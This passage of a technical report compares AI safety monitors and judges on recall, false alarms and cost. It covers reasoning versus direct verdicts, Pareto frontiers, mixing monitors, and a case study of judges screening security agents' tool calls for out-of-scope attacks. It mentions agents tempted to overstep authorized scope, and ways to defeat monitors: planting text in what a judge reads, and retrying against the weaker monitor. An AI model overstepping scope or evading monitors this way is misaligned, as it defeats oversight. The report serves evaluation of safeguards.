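Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to reasoning that pushes scores towards 0 or 1. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose two monitors each score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items.

| Score | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
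| Reasoning monitor, 0.99 | 900 | 30 |
| Reasoning monitor, 0.01 | 100 | 970 |
| Direct monitor, 0.9 | 500 | 8 |
| Direct monitor, 0.6 | 350 | 62 |
| Direct monitor, 0.2 | 150 | 930 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning monitor is right 93.5% of the time and the direct monitor 89%. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, the limit is 10 false alarms. Raising the direct monitor's threshold to 0.7 leaves 8 false alarms and a recall of 50%. No threshold works for the reasoning monitor, because its 30 false alarms have the same score as its 900 correct catches. At best, the operator can flag a random third of those 930 items, for a recall of 30%.

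Extreme scores lower recall only when false alarms score as high as correct catches. If all the correct catches scored 0.9999 and all the false alarms 0.999, a threshold between them would separate the two perfectly.

To see how wrong scores become so extreme, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the score at that point. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. On average, the scores of false alarms rose steadily during the reasoning. But this average includes only items that ended above 0.5, and any group chosen that way is likely to show some increase, so the comparison of all the scores is stronger evidence. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, while direct verdicts produced more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including for items the model got wrong.

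Reasoning also corrects many errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without special training wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. However, its accuracy on the safety benchmarks fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, presumably because it also missed more harmful items. That trade-off may suit an operator who uses the default threshold, but one who needs even fewer false alarms has to separate those that remain from the correctly flagged items, which is hard to do using the model's scores.

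Na later compared a reasoning monitor with a small direct one, both trained on GuardReasoner's data. The reasoning monitor's scores again moved towards the extremes, and the direct monitor kept far more of its recall at a strict false positive rate. But direct monitors can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often monitors are wrong with more than 90% confidence. It reports a substantially higher rate for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate direct monitors in its tests, than for its own monitor, which scores differently. An operator therefore can't assume that a direct monitor's scores will be easy to adjust.

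### Averaging the two modes

As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues propose scoring each item once with reasoning and once without, then averaging the two scores. On the COVID-19 questions, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, higher than in either mode alone.

The results on safety data are less encouraging. These are simple averages over the five general-purpose models that the study tested this way:

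| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 21.8% | 31.1% | 30.6% |

Averaging has recall nearly as high as the direct verdict's and is slightly more accurate than reasoning. Most of its accuracy gain over the direct verdict comes from the smallest model, with one billion parameters. For the other four models, the gain is about one percentage point.

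Averaging also takes longer than either mode alone. Sreedhar and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds for a direct verdict and about 0.051 for one with full reasoning, so running both takes 0.070 seconds, 3.7 times as long as the direct verdict alone. Both modes read the same text, so storing the results of reading it would save a little time, but the monitor would still have to generate all the reasoning. For someone who only runs at a 1% false positive rate, averaging would take several times as long as a direct verdict for about the same recall on these safety data.

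A cheaper change is to instruct the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. When K2-Think reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its recall on one benchmark from 35.9% to 55.0% at a 1% false positive rate. But verdicts given without reasoning still did better overall across the benchmarks.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the verdict

If one sentence of reasoning works as well as fifteen, the verdict may already be fixed before the model starts writing. Na tested this by training the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same data with and without reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, F1 averaged 0.8135 with reasoning and 0.8142 without, over three training runs. Na estimates that reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation. A smaller monitor of a different design, with 395 million parameters, scored 0.829 without reasoning,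 though it also started from a newer base model.

Na then had the reasoning monitor write its reasoning again for the same items, with different random word choices. The majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. In Na's later study of monitors that also read images, 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed. Together with the equal F1 scores, these stable verdicts suggest that the reasoning contributed little here. Stability alone doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, since a good argument should reach the same conclusion each time.

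*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* describes ARBITER, a monitor that argues both sides and then compares them. Two people read its reasoning on 200 test items and found that the conclusion of the comparison matched the final label about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the verdict didn't follow from the reasoning, so an operator can't always learn from the reasoning why ARBITER flagged something.

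In results listed by Sai and colleagues, however, reasoning raised the average F1 of GPT-4o, used as an off-the-shelf monitor, from 0.742 to 0.806 on requests and from 0.659 to 0.743 on replies. The trained monitors of Sreedhar and colleagues gained much less from reasoning, with average gains across the standard benchmarks of 0.009 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.023 for Gemma-3-4B. This may be because a general model has to work out how the policy applies to each item, while a trained monitor has already learned this from thousands of labelled examples. Na offers another possible explanation, that current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help.

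### Shorter and hidden reasoning

Three monitors from 2026 are designed to keep the benefits of reasoning with less compute. ARBITER limits its reasoning to 88 tokens, with 24 for each of the two arguments and 40 for the comparison. Standard fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so a long reasoning trace affects training far more than the one-word label that states the verdict. ARBITER's training instead averages the error within each part of the output, then adds the averages with different weights, including 1.0 for the label and 0.1 for the reasoning.

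The researchers trained versions of the monitor on three datasets and tested each version on all three. Averaged over the nine combinations, the F1 scores for requests are:

| Type of reasoning | Standard training | ARBITER's training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | not tested |
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.697 | 0.789 |
| Two arguments and a comparison | 0.734 | 0.799 |

With standard training, ordinary reasoning did worse than no reasoning in all nine combinations. ARBITER, in the bottom right cell, beat the direct monitor in eight of nine, by 0.015 on average, but took about ten times as long per item. It is hard to credit the reasoning with this gain because the table has no result for the direct monitor with the new training method. That method helped so much in the other two rows that it might also have improved the direct monitor, making it nearly as good as ARBITER, or better, in about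 a tenth of the processing time.

CoLaGuard, the monitor built by Sai and colleagues, reasons without writing. Normally a language model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, into a word and then reads that word as its next input. CoLaGuard skips the word and feeds a vector back in directly. This vector combines the internal state, *h*, with an average, *e*, of the vectors for the words the model was most likely to write next:

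next input = 0.6 × *h* + 0.4 × *e*

In the larger version of the monitor, a small additional network then adjusts the result. CoLaGuard first learns to write out full traces, and then the researchers replace the written steps with these vectors one at a time. They stop at six, because about 80% of the training examples have no more than six steps of reasoning. Their results for models with 8 billion parameters are:

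| Monitor | Average F1 | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (direct) | 0.756 | 111 ms |
| CoLaGuard, with hidden steps removed | 0.809 | 236 ms |
| CoLaGuard, with six hidden steps | 0.838 | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 0.838 | 4,408 ms |

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner in about a thirteenth of the time. Its F1 rose with each increase in hidden steps, from zero to two, four and six, so the steps do contribute to its verdicts. The comparison with direct monitors is less informative because Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data, and the version of CoLaGuard without hidden steps was trained to use six before they were removed. A fairer comparison would train the same base model on the same labels without reasoning. Na did this with a smaller model and found no difference.

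LR-Guard, built by Islam and colleagues, processes all its hidden reasoning in a single pass, whereas CoLaGuard has to finish each hidden step before starting the next. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of the request, 8 for each of ARBITER's two arguments and 16 for the comparison. Training makes its internal states at these tokens similar to ARBITER's when ARBITER writes the corresponding text.

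LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data, with an average of 0.798 against 0.796. It takes about 0.061 seconds per item in batches of 50, even when it also lists the harmful phrases it found. That is about an eleventh of ARBITER's time and close to the 0.067 seconds of the direct monitor that ARBITER's developers timed. If these figures hold on other hardware, this kind of reasoning adds almost no time to a decision.

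However, operators cannot read hidden reasoning. LR-Guard can produce a written version on request, but only after the verdict, and it learned to do this by imitating ARBITER's text. The explanation may help a reviewer, but it may not reflect how the monitor reached its decision.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used small models. The trained safety monitors have at most 8 billion parameters, and many build on Llama models from 2024. The largest open model in the safety comparisons has 32 billion parameters. A stronger model might use long reasoning to uncover harm that a small one can't recognise, but its verdicts without reasoning would probably improve too. The results therefore don't show whether longer reasoning would be worth using in a monitor built on a much more capable model.

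Wrong labels can also distort recall at low false positive rates. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 items labelled "harmless" are really harmful. A perfect monitor would flag all 15 and appear to have a false positive rate of 1.5%. To bring this below 1%, the tester would have to raise the threshold, and the monitor would then miss some harmful items. A monitor that gives nearly all harmful items the same top score would miss most of them at the higher threshold. Label errors therefore lower measured recall most for monitors with extreme scores, especially if those monitors recognise disguised harm that the labellers missed.

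It is unclear how common such label errors are. No model that Chegini and colleagues tested on SafeRLHF, a set of 2,000 replies, was right more than 71% of the time, which suggests that many of its labels are wrong or debatable. But label errors probably don't explain the whole gap between the modes. The direct verdict still led by 16.6 percentage points at a 5% false positive rate, where 15 bad labels in 1,000 would account for less than a third of the permitted false alarms.

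Some of the test sets are also very small. The Aegis safety test has 359 items, and the recall figures in *Reasoning's Razor* imply that only 127 are harmless, so a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. A threshold that flags 3% of harmless traffic in general would have about a 10% chance of staying within that limit. XSTest has 446 items, of which about 368 are harmless, so it allows three false alarms. With reasoning, recall on XSTest was 0%, compared with 78.2% without it, but this difference depends on the scores of a handful of items.

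The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the fine-tuned model had higher recall without reasoning on all nine sets, including one with 3,021 items. An operator who wants to know how large the difference is for a particular monitor needs a much larger test. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 harmless items, more than three times the total number of items in the largest of these sets.

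## How should cost and errors be reported together?

Combining recall, false positive rate and cost into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each. An operator can often rule out some monitors before making that decision, because another monitor is at least as good on every measure.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One monitor dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of monitors that no other monitor dominates. The table adds three invented monitors to A and B and lists all five in order of cost.

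| Monitor | Cost per item | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 2% |
| C | 3 | 78% | 2.5% |
| D | 8 | 82% | 1.5% |
| B | 20 | 90% | 0.5% |
| E | 30 | 89% | 0.5% |

Only a monitor that costs the same or less can dominate another, so each row needs to be compared only with the rows above it. Nothing is cheaper than A, so A is on the frontier. C costs more than A, catches less harm and raises more false alarms, so A dominates it. D costs eight times as much as A but makes fewer errors of both kinds, and B makes fewer still, so both are on the frontier. E has the same false positive rate as B but lower recall and a higher cost, so B dominates it.

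The frontier therefore consists of A, D and B. An operator can drop C and E without knowing how much a missed item or a false alarm costs, but needs both figures to choose among the other three. A monitor on the frontier isn't necessarily good, because the cheapest monitor is always on it, however bad its verdicts are.

### From three measures to two

Three measures are hard to plot together, and using all three also lets weak monitors stay on the frontier. Suppose a sixth monitor had a recall of 60%, a false positive rate of 0.4% and a cost of 40 units. It would be on the frontier because its false positive rate is the lowest, even though B might do better at half the cost with a slightly higher threshold.

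Moving a monitor's threshold changes its recall and false positive rate but not its cost, so each monitor offers many combinations of the two rates at the same cost. The usual solution is to set every monitor's threshold to give the same false positive rate, then plot recall against cost. This follows the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which selects the highest recall under a fixed limit on the false positive rate. The limit should depend on how many false positives the operator's reviewers can handle.

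Which monitor is best can depend on the limit set on the false positive rate. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers, each of which is best at a different limit. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, Lynx-8B caught more unsupported answers with reasoning than without it at a false positive rate of 15%, but fewer at 1%. Both versions would therefore be on the frontier in a plot at 15%, but the reasoning version would drop off it at 1%, where the direct version is cheaper and catches more. A report should show results for at least two limits, unless it is for one operator whose limit is known.

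Comparing monitors at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, requires a score from each monitor so that the tester can adjust the threshold for blocking. A language model that outputs only "allow" or "block" has no threshold to adjust. If the model's word probabilities are available, they can serve as the score. Otherwise the report has to give the false positive and false negative rates separately and compare monitors on both, along with cost.

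### Log-space AUROC

Recall at a single low false positive rate is noisy because it can depend on the scores of a handful of harmless items. To reduce this noise, Cunningham and colleagues plot recall against the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% and measure the area under the curve, which they call log-space AUROC (area under the ROC curve). They then plot this area against each classifier's cost. For the trained models, they average results over three training runs with the data in different orders.

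On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase has the same width. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% fills half of the plot, whereas on an ordinary ROC curve it takes up less than 1% of the width. Dividing the area by the width of the range turns it into an average recall:

average recall = (1 / ln(*f*₂/*f*₁)) × ∫ (recall at *f*) / *f* d*f*, from *f*₁ to *f*₂

Here *f* is the false positive rate, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the ends of the range. Dividing by *f* gives lower rates more weight.

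The fine-tuned model of Chegini and colleagues had similar ordinary areas with and without reasoning (0.855 and 0.884), but its average recall between 0.1% and 5% was about 0.17 with reasoning and 0.39 without. These averages come from joining the published recall figures with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

Readers used to ordinary AUROC may misjudge log-space AUROC, because random guessing scores 0.5 on the first and only about 0.02 on the second when it covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The score also depends on that range, so a report has to state it. The low end of the range still relies on few items. With 2,000 harmless items, thresholds between 0.1% and 1% produce only 2 to 20 false alarms. Log-space AUROC suits researchers who are comparing designs, but an operator with a known limit on the false positive rate learns more from the recall at that limit.

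### Mixing two monitors at random

Suppose an operator can spend an average of 5 units per item. No monitor in the table costs 5 units, but the operator can send a random share *p* of the items to B and the rest to A. The results are then weighted averages:

cost = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 20

recall = (1 − *p*) × 80% + *p* × 90%

false positive rate = (1 − *p*) × 2% + *p* × 0.5%

A cost of 5 units requires *p* = 4/19, so B gets 21% of the items. Recall is then 82.1% and the false positive rate is 1.68%. On the stream of 1,000,000 items, the mix catches about 821 harmful ones and raises about 16,800 false alarms. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the results move along a straight line from A to B, and the operator can choose any point on it.

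D costs 8 units. For the same average cost, the operator could send a random 37% of items to B and the rest to A, which gives a recall of 83.7% and a false positive rate of 1.45%. D has a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, so the random mix does better on both kinds of error, even though neither A nor B dominates D on its own.

On a plot of recall against cost, the points that random mixing can't beat lie on the upper edge of the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. This edge is a fairer baseline than the separate monitors because anyone who has two monitors can reach the line between them by mixing them at random, with no further research. A new monitor that falls below the edge doesn't yet justify its cost, because a mix of existing monitors has higher recall at the same cost.

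The hull should start at zero cost and zero harmful items caught, because flagging nothing is free. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) includes that point in its comparison of AI agents because a developer can always choose not to use one. A very cheap monitor therefore has to beat running A on a random half of the traffic, which catches 40% of harmful items for half a unit.

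Provost and Fawcett worked out this argument for ROC curves. They plot each classifier by its recall and false positive rate and draw the hull around the points. For an operator who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors, some classifier on the hull is always at least as good as any below it, whatever the base rate and the costs of the two types of error. They also prove that an operator can reach any point between two neighbouring classifiers on the hull by choosing between them with a weighted coin toss. The cost of running the monitors averages in the same way, so the argument extends to cost as a third measure. Mixing is most useful to an operator with a hard limit that falls between two monitors, such as a budget of 5 units.

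*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested real systems on 164 programming problems. A single call to GPT-4 per problem solved 89.6% of them for $1.93 in total. A method that started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones when the code failed its tests solved 85.0% for $0.27. Calling GPT-4 up to five times, with more randomness in later attempts, solved 93.2% for $2.45. No tested method beat the single call on both cost and accuracy. But using the $2.45 method on a random 76% of the problems and the $0.27 method on the rest would solve about 91.2% for the same $1.93, so the study leaves the single call off its cost-accuracy frontier.

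The straight line doesn't apply to precision or F1, because they are ratios. The F1 of a mix is not the weighted average of the two F1 scores. On the traffic in the example, A has an F1 of 0.07 and B has 0.26. A straight line would give the 5-unit mix an F1 of 0.11, but the real figure is 0.09. On a plot of F1 against cost, the tester should calculate each mix's F1 from the underlying error rates.

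Random mixing is more useful as a baseline than as a system to deploy. In the 5-unit mix, an attacker faces the weaker monitor 79% of the time and can try again after each failure. Sending B the items that A scores as suspicious should also catch more harm than sending it items at random.

### How certain is a frontier?

Every point on the plot is an estimate, so it needs error bars for both cost and recall. The cost error bar comes from the bootstrap described earlier. The recall error bar depends mainly on the number of harmful items. With 200 of them, a measured recall of 90% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. If the tester also used the test data to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, they have to set it again in every bootstrap resample, or the error bar will be too short.

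In a 2024 study, Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent five times and calculated 95% intervals for accuracy and total cost. For one agent, the five runs cost between $6.19 and $9.63. The intervals measure how much the results vary when the same agent repeats the same 164 problems. With a different set of 164 problems, an accuracy of 93% could shift by about 4 points either way, more than the gaps between the best agents.

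A frontier also tends to look better than it is, because it consists of the options that scored best. Suppose ten monitors all cost the same and have a true recall of 80%. On a test with 200 harmful items, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck alone. A tester who plots forty combinations and draws a line through the best selects in this way at every cost level. Testers can correct for this by choosing the thresholds and the frontier on one set of items and reporting the results on another. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds on a validation set and report errors on test data that shares no prompts with it.

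Testers can also use the bootstrap to estimate how reliably each monitor stays on the frontier. They resample the test items, keeping all the monitors' results for each item together because several monitors often get the same difficult item wrong. For each resample, they recalculate every monitor's recall and cost and work out which monitors are on the frontier. They can then report the percentage of resamples in which each monitor is on the frontier.

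In the table, B dominates E because its recall is one point higher and it costs 10 units less. If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, E would have the higher recall in about a third of resamples with 200 harmful items, and in about 15% with 2,000. In those resamples, E would join the frontier of recall and cost. A report that simply called E dominated after the smaller test would overstate the evidence.

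Kramár and colleagues use a similar calculation for a narrower question, and report a bootstrap probability above 95% that a probe found by automated search outperforms the other baselines. Their plot of error against cost also shows why a report should print its numbers in a table. Three of the probes cost almost the same, so they moved two of the points to the right by a quarter to keep them apart. The caption explains this, but anyone reading those two costs off the plot alone would get them wrong.

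### Prices change, so token counts matter too

If B's provider cut its price by 80%, B would cost 4 units instead of 20 and would dominate D. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by that much after its release, according to the 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues. The same study compares frontiers in dollars and in tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model from Anthropic, was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one.

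The right frontier depends on the reader. An operator needs dollar costs because a token from one model can cost over a hundred times as much as a token from another. A researcher studying a method's efficiency needs a measure that stays the same when a company changes its prices. The 2024 study recommends publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can insert current prices. Its researchers built a small web page that does the calculation. Reports on monitors should also include cached token counts.

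### A full example: ScopeJudge

Caldwell and colleagues apply much of this to monitors for security agents. These agents look for weaknesses in a client's computer systems and may attack only the systems the client has agreed to. The same command can be permitted on one machine and a crime on another, so the monitor, or judge, has to work out the limits from the user's request. It checks each tool call before the call runs.

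The ScopeJudge dataset contains 4,897 tool calls from 100 sessions, on tasks designed to tempt agents to act outside their authorized scope. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and by majority vote 7.7% were violations. The researchers kept this rate instead of adding more violations so that precision and F1 would be realistic for this kind of work.

They tested eight language models as judges, each with five amounts of context:

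- a general policy and the proposed call
- the same, plus the user's request
- the same, plus the agent's earlier calls
- the same, plus summaries of what those calls returned
- the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning

The forty combinations made 195,880 decisions for about $812. The table shows seven of the combinations. Its false positive rates are approximate and are calculated from the published precision, recall and base rate.

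| Judge and context | Cost per 1,000 calls | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, request | $0.77 | 80.1% | 10.5% | 0.524 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, request | $1.84 | 90.7% | 19.1% | 0.433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request | $2.03 | 80.8% | 9.3% | 0.553 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | $3.22 | 87.2% | 7.2% | 0.637 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request | $4.20 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 0.547 |
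| GLM-5.2, full transcript | $6.01 | 86.2% | 6.4% | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, full transcript | $17.64 | 84.1% | 8.2% | 0.595 |

With only the general policy, seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations, because the policy doesn't specify which machines are off limits. Adding the request raised recall to between 60% and 94%. Further context had mixed results. For four of the eight models, adding only the request gave the best F1, and it cost less than any of the longer versions. Opus with the full transcript cost four times as much as with only the request and caught fewer violations, though it also raised fewer false alarms.

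Caldwell and colleagues recommend two settings. For operators who watch their costs, they suggest GLM-5.2, an open model, given the request and earlier calls. For work in which a single violation is unacceptable, they suggest Opus, given only the request. Per 1,000 calls, the Opus setting catches about 5 more violations than the GLM setting, raises about 50 more false alarms and costs 98 cents more.

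Whether these settings look sensible depends on the measures used. On F1 and cost, the GLM setting dominates the Opus one. On recall and cost, Claude Haiku 4.5 dominates the GLM setting, because that comparison ignores Haiku's many false alarms. Neither recommended setting is dominated when the comparison includes recall, false positive rate and cost. This is a good reason to publish all three, even when the main plot shows only two.

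Twelve of the 40 combinations are on the study's frontier of F1 and cost. Two of them catch fewer than 1% of violations and are on the frontier because they are so cheap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the request is also on it, but a random mix of two other settings would do better at the same cost of $2.03. Sending 51% of calls to the recommended GLM setting and the rest to Qwen3.6-35B with the request would give a recall of about 83.8% and a false positive rate of about 8.8%.

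Some of the differences are too small to trust. Giving GLM-5.2 summaries of earlier results raised its F1 from 0.637 to 0.639 and its cost by half. That 0.002 gain keeps the longer version on the frontier, but the researchers ran each combination once and give no confidence intervals. With about 377 violations, a recall of 87% is uncertain by at least 3 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the violations come from only 100 sessions and several may repeat the same mistake, so a bootstrap should resample whole sessions. The study's main plot also shows each model with whichever context scored best on these same calls, which inflates all eight models' scores.

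Caldwell and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each expert against the majority vote of the other experts. The experts averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best judge's 0.656 is above the weakest expert but below the average. Caldwell and colleagues treat 0.78 as a reference point for what a monitor can achieve. A good monitor could score higher, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual experts' mistakes.

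The false positive rates would be a problem where violations are rarer. If one call in 1,000 were a violation instead of one in 13, the precision of the recommended GLM setting would fall from 50% to about 1.2%. The test also doesn't include attackers who try to fool the judge, for example by planting text in the results it reads. That risk grows with the amount of context, so the longer versions may be worse value than they appear in the table.

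### Where the practice comes from

Plots of accuracy against cost became common in AI evaluation through work on agents. In 2024, developers of coding agents were competing for the highest score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and rarely reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues compared three of these agents with the simple methods described above. The most expensive agent cost $134.50 and solved 88.0% of the problems, while repeated calls to GPT-4 cost $2.45 and solved more.

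They argued mainly that developers can raise accuracy by paying for more model calls, so a ranking by accuracy alone rewards spending. The same applies to monitors that take a majority vote over several verdicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, adopts the advice to report accuracy and cost together but notes that only one study supports it.

The group's later project, Princeton University's *HAL*, is a public leaderboard that lists each agent's cost in dollars next to its accuracy. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, two agents both scored 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74. In the 2025 results, fewer than a third of the models were on the cost-accuracy frontier of a typical benchmark, and the most expensive model was on it in only one of nine benchmarks. The team has paused adding new models so that it can work on measuring reliability.

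Other leaderboards now publish costs too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, added the average cost, time and output tokens per task to its main index in June. Costs then ranged from $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44, to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. The average weights each benchmark by its share of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking Methodology*), so a reader with a different mix of tasks would pay a different amount. For cached tokens, the company uses live measurements of how often each model's cache is typically hit, rather than relying on the single test run, whose caching may be unusual (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

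ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, plots score against cost per task and joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels. Reports on reasoning monitors could copy this, because the joined points show whether extra reasoning improves the score. The plot leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. *Open Agent Leaderboard* also draws a frontier of accuracy against spending.

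These leaderboards can use a two-dimensional plot because the only result they count is a solved task. Anyone who copies the format for monitors has to add the false positive rate, either as a fixed limit or as an extra column.

### A reporting checklist

- State the base rate of the test set and the numbers of harmful and harmless items.
- Give each monitor's recall at one or more stated false positive rates, or both error rates if it has no adjustable threshold.
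- Give the mean cost per decision with its unit, the average input, cached and output tokens, the exact model and the date of the prices.
- Count the failed and unfinished verdicts and explain how they affect the results.
- Put 95% intervals on errors and cost, and say whether the bootstrap resampled items or whole sessions.
- Choose thresholds and the frontier on different data from the data that produce the final figures.
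- Draw the convex hull, starting from the free option of flagging nothing.
- Report how often each monitor stays on the frontier when the items are resampled.
- Print the figures behind the plot in a table.

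## Which monitor is the better buy once errors have a price?

Monitors A, D and B are all on the frontier, so an operator choosing between them has to weigh errors against running costs. The usual method is to price each kind of error in the same unit as the running cost and add the two together.

### Expected total cost

Let *h* be the cost of handling one alarm and *m* the cost of one missed harmful item. Then

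expected total cost per item = running cost + *h* × share of items flagged + *m* × share of items that are harmful and missed

On the stream of 1,000,000 items, A raises 20,780 alarms (800 true and 19,980 false) and misses 200 harmful items. B raises 5,895 alarms and misses 100. Per item, the totals are

A: 1 + 0.02078 × *h* + 0.0002 × *m*

B: 20 + 0.005895 × *h* + 0.0001 × *m*

If an alarm costs 500 units to handle and a miss costs 100,000, monitor A costs 31.4 units per item and monitor B costs 32.9, so A is slightly cheaper. Raising the cost of an alarm to 1,000 units makes B cheaper, at 35.9 units per item compared with 41.8 for A.

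B costs 19 million units more to run, raises 14,885 fewer alarms and misses 100 fewer harmful items. It is therefore the better buy when

14,885 × *h* + 100 × *m* > 19,000,000

If misses cost nothing, B is the better buy only when handling an alarm costs more than about 1,276 units. That threshold falls to about 605 units if a miss costs 100,000. If alarms cost nothing to handle, B is the better buy only when a miss costs more than 190,000 units.

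Suppose a unit is a hundredth of a cent, so that B costs $0.002 per verdict, close to the $0.0019 calculated earlier. 1,276 units is then about 13 cents. At $30 an hour, a reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm costs 50 cents per alarm, nearly four times as much. B would add $1,900 to the computing bill and save about $7,400 of reviewers' time. Where people check the alarms, an expensive monitor with few false alarms can easily be cheaper overall. If the software automatically refuses whatever the monitor flags, there are no wages to save, and the main harm from a false alarm is an annoyed user, which is harder to estimate.

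An operator can also flag nothing, which costs 0.001 × *m* per item. If misses cost nothing, this would be cheaper than either monitor, so the figure of 1,276 matters only to an operator who has to run one of the two. The table shows which option is cheapest as the cost of a miss rises.

| Cost of handling an alarm | Flag nothing is cheapest if a miss costs | A is cheapest if a miss costs | B is cheapest if a miss costs |
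|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 3,800 | 3,800 to 175,000 | over 175,000 |
| 500 | under 14,200 | 14,200 to 116,000 | over 116,000 |
| 1,000 | under 27,200 | 27,200 to 41,200 | over 41,200 |
| 2,000 | under 35,300 | never | over 35,300 |

Monitor D is missing because either A or B is always cheaper, whatever the prices. The random mix of A and B beats D at the same running cost, and the total cost of a mix always lies between A's and B's, so the cheaper of the two also beats D.

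Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, built a similar sum for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. They add two costs that also apply to AI monitors. A false alarm costs the response plus a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user, and a correct alarm costs the response plus any damage the attacker has already done. If half the damage is done by the time the alarm goes off, each of B's 100 extra catches saves only half of *m*. A reasoning monitor takes longer to decide than a direct one, so each of its catches may save less.

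### The threshold that the prices imply

The same prices determine where the operator should set the threshold. If a monitor estimates that an item has a probability *p* of being harmful, the operator has already paid for that verdict, so the running cost no longer matters. Flagging the item costs *h* whether or not it is harmful. Letting it through costs *m* if it is harmful, or *p* × *m* on average. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × *m* is greater than *h*, so the threshold is *h*/*m*. If an alarm costs 500 units and a miss costs 100,000, the threshold is 0.5%.

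Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule, in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own cost:

threshold = (*FP* − *TN*) / (*FP* − *TN* + *FN* − *TP*)

Here *FP* is the cost of flagging a harmless item, *TN* is the cost of letting a harmless item through, *FN* is the cost of letting a harmful item through, and *TP* is the cost of flagging a harmful item. If a false alarm costs 2,000 units (500 to handle and 1,500 in annoyance to the user), a missed harmful item costs 100,000, and a correct flag costs 500, the threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 100,000 − 500), or about 2%.

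The 0.5% threshold applies to probabilities on real traffic. If a monitor learned from data that were half harmful, its scores are far too high for traffic where 0.1% of items are harmful. Elkan also shows how to convert these scores, assuming that harmful items look the same in the training data and real traffic, and that harmless items do too. Here, the odds of harm on real traffic are the monitor's odds divided by 999, so a true probability of 0.5% corresponds to a score of about 0.83.

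The rule also requires scores that are accurate as probabilities. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing a medical model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients equally well, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer is told it is 4% and may turn down a biopsy. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier's scores are too extreme, as those of reasoning monitors often are. The operator can calculate the total cost at every threshold on a labelled set of items and choose the cheapest. Kramár and colleagues do something similar with weights instead of prices, giving false positives the most weight. A fair comparison of A and B would set each at its own cheapest threshold, which could change the break-even prices above.

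Accuracy remains popular even though it weighs both errors equally, which implies a threshold of 50%. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

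The costs are easy to list incorrectly. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5 and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer is good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. The equivalent mistake with monitors is to charge for each miss and also credit each catch with the harm it prevented. B's 100 extra catches would then count as 200, and at 100,000 units per miss B would seem worth buying even if alarms cost nothing.

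### Cost curves and decision curves

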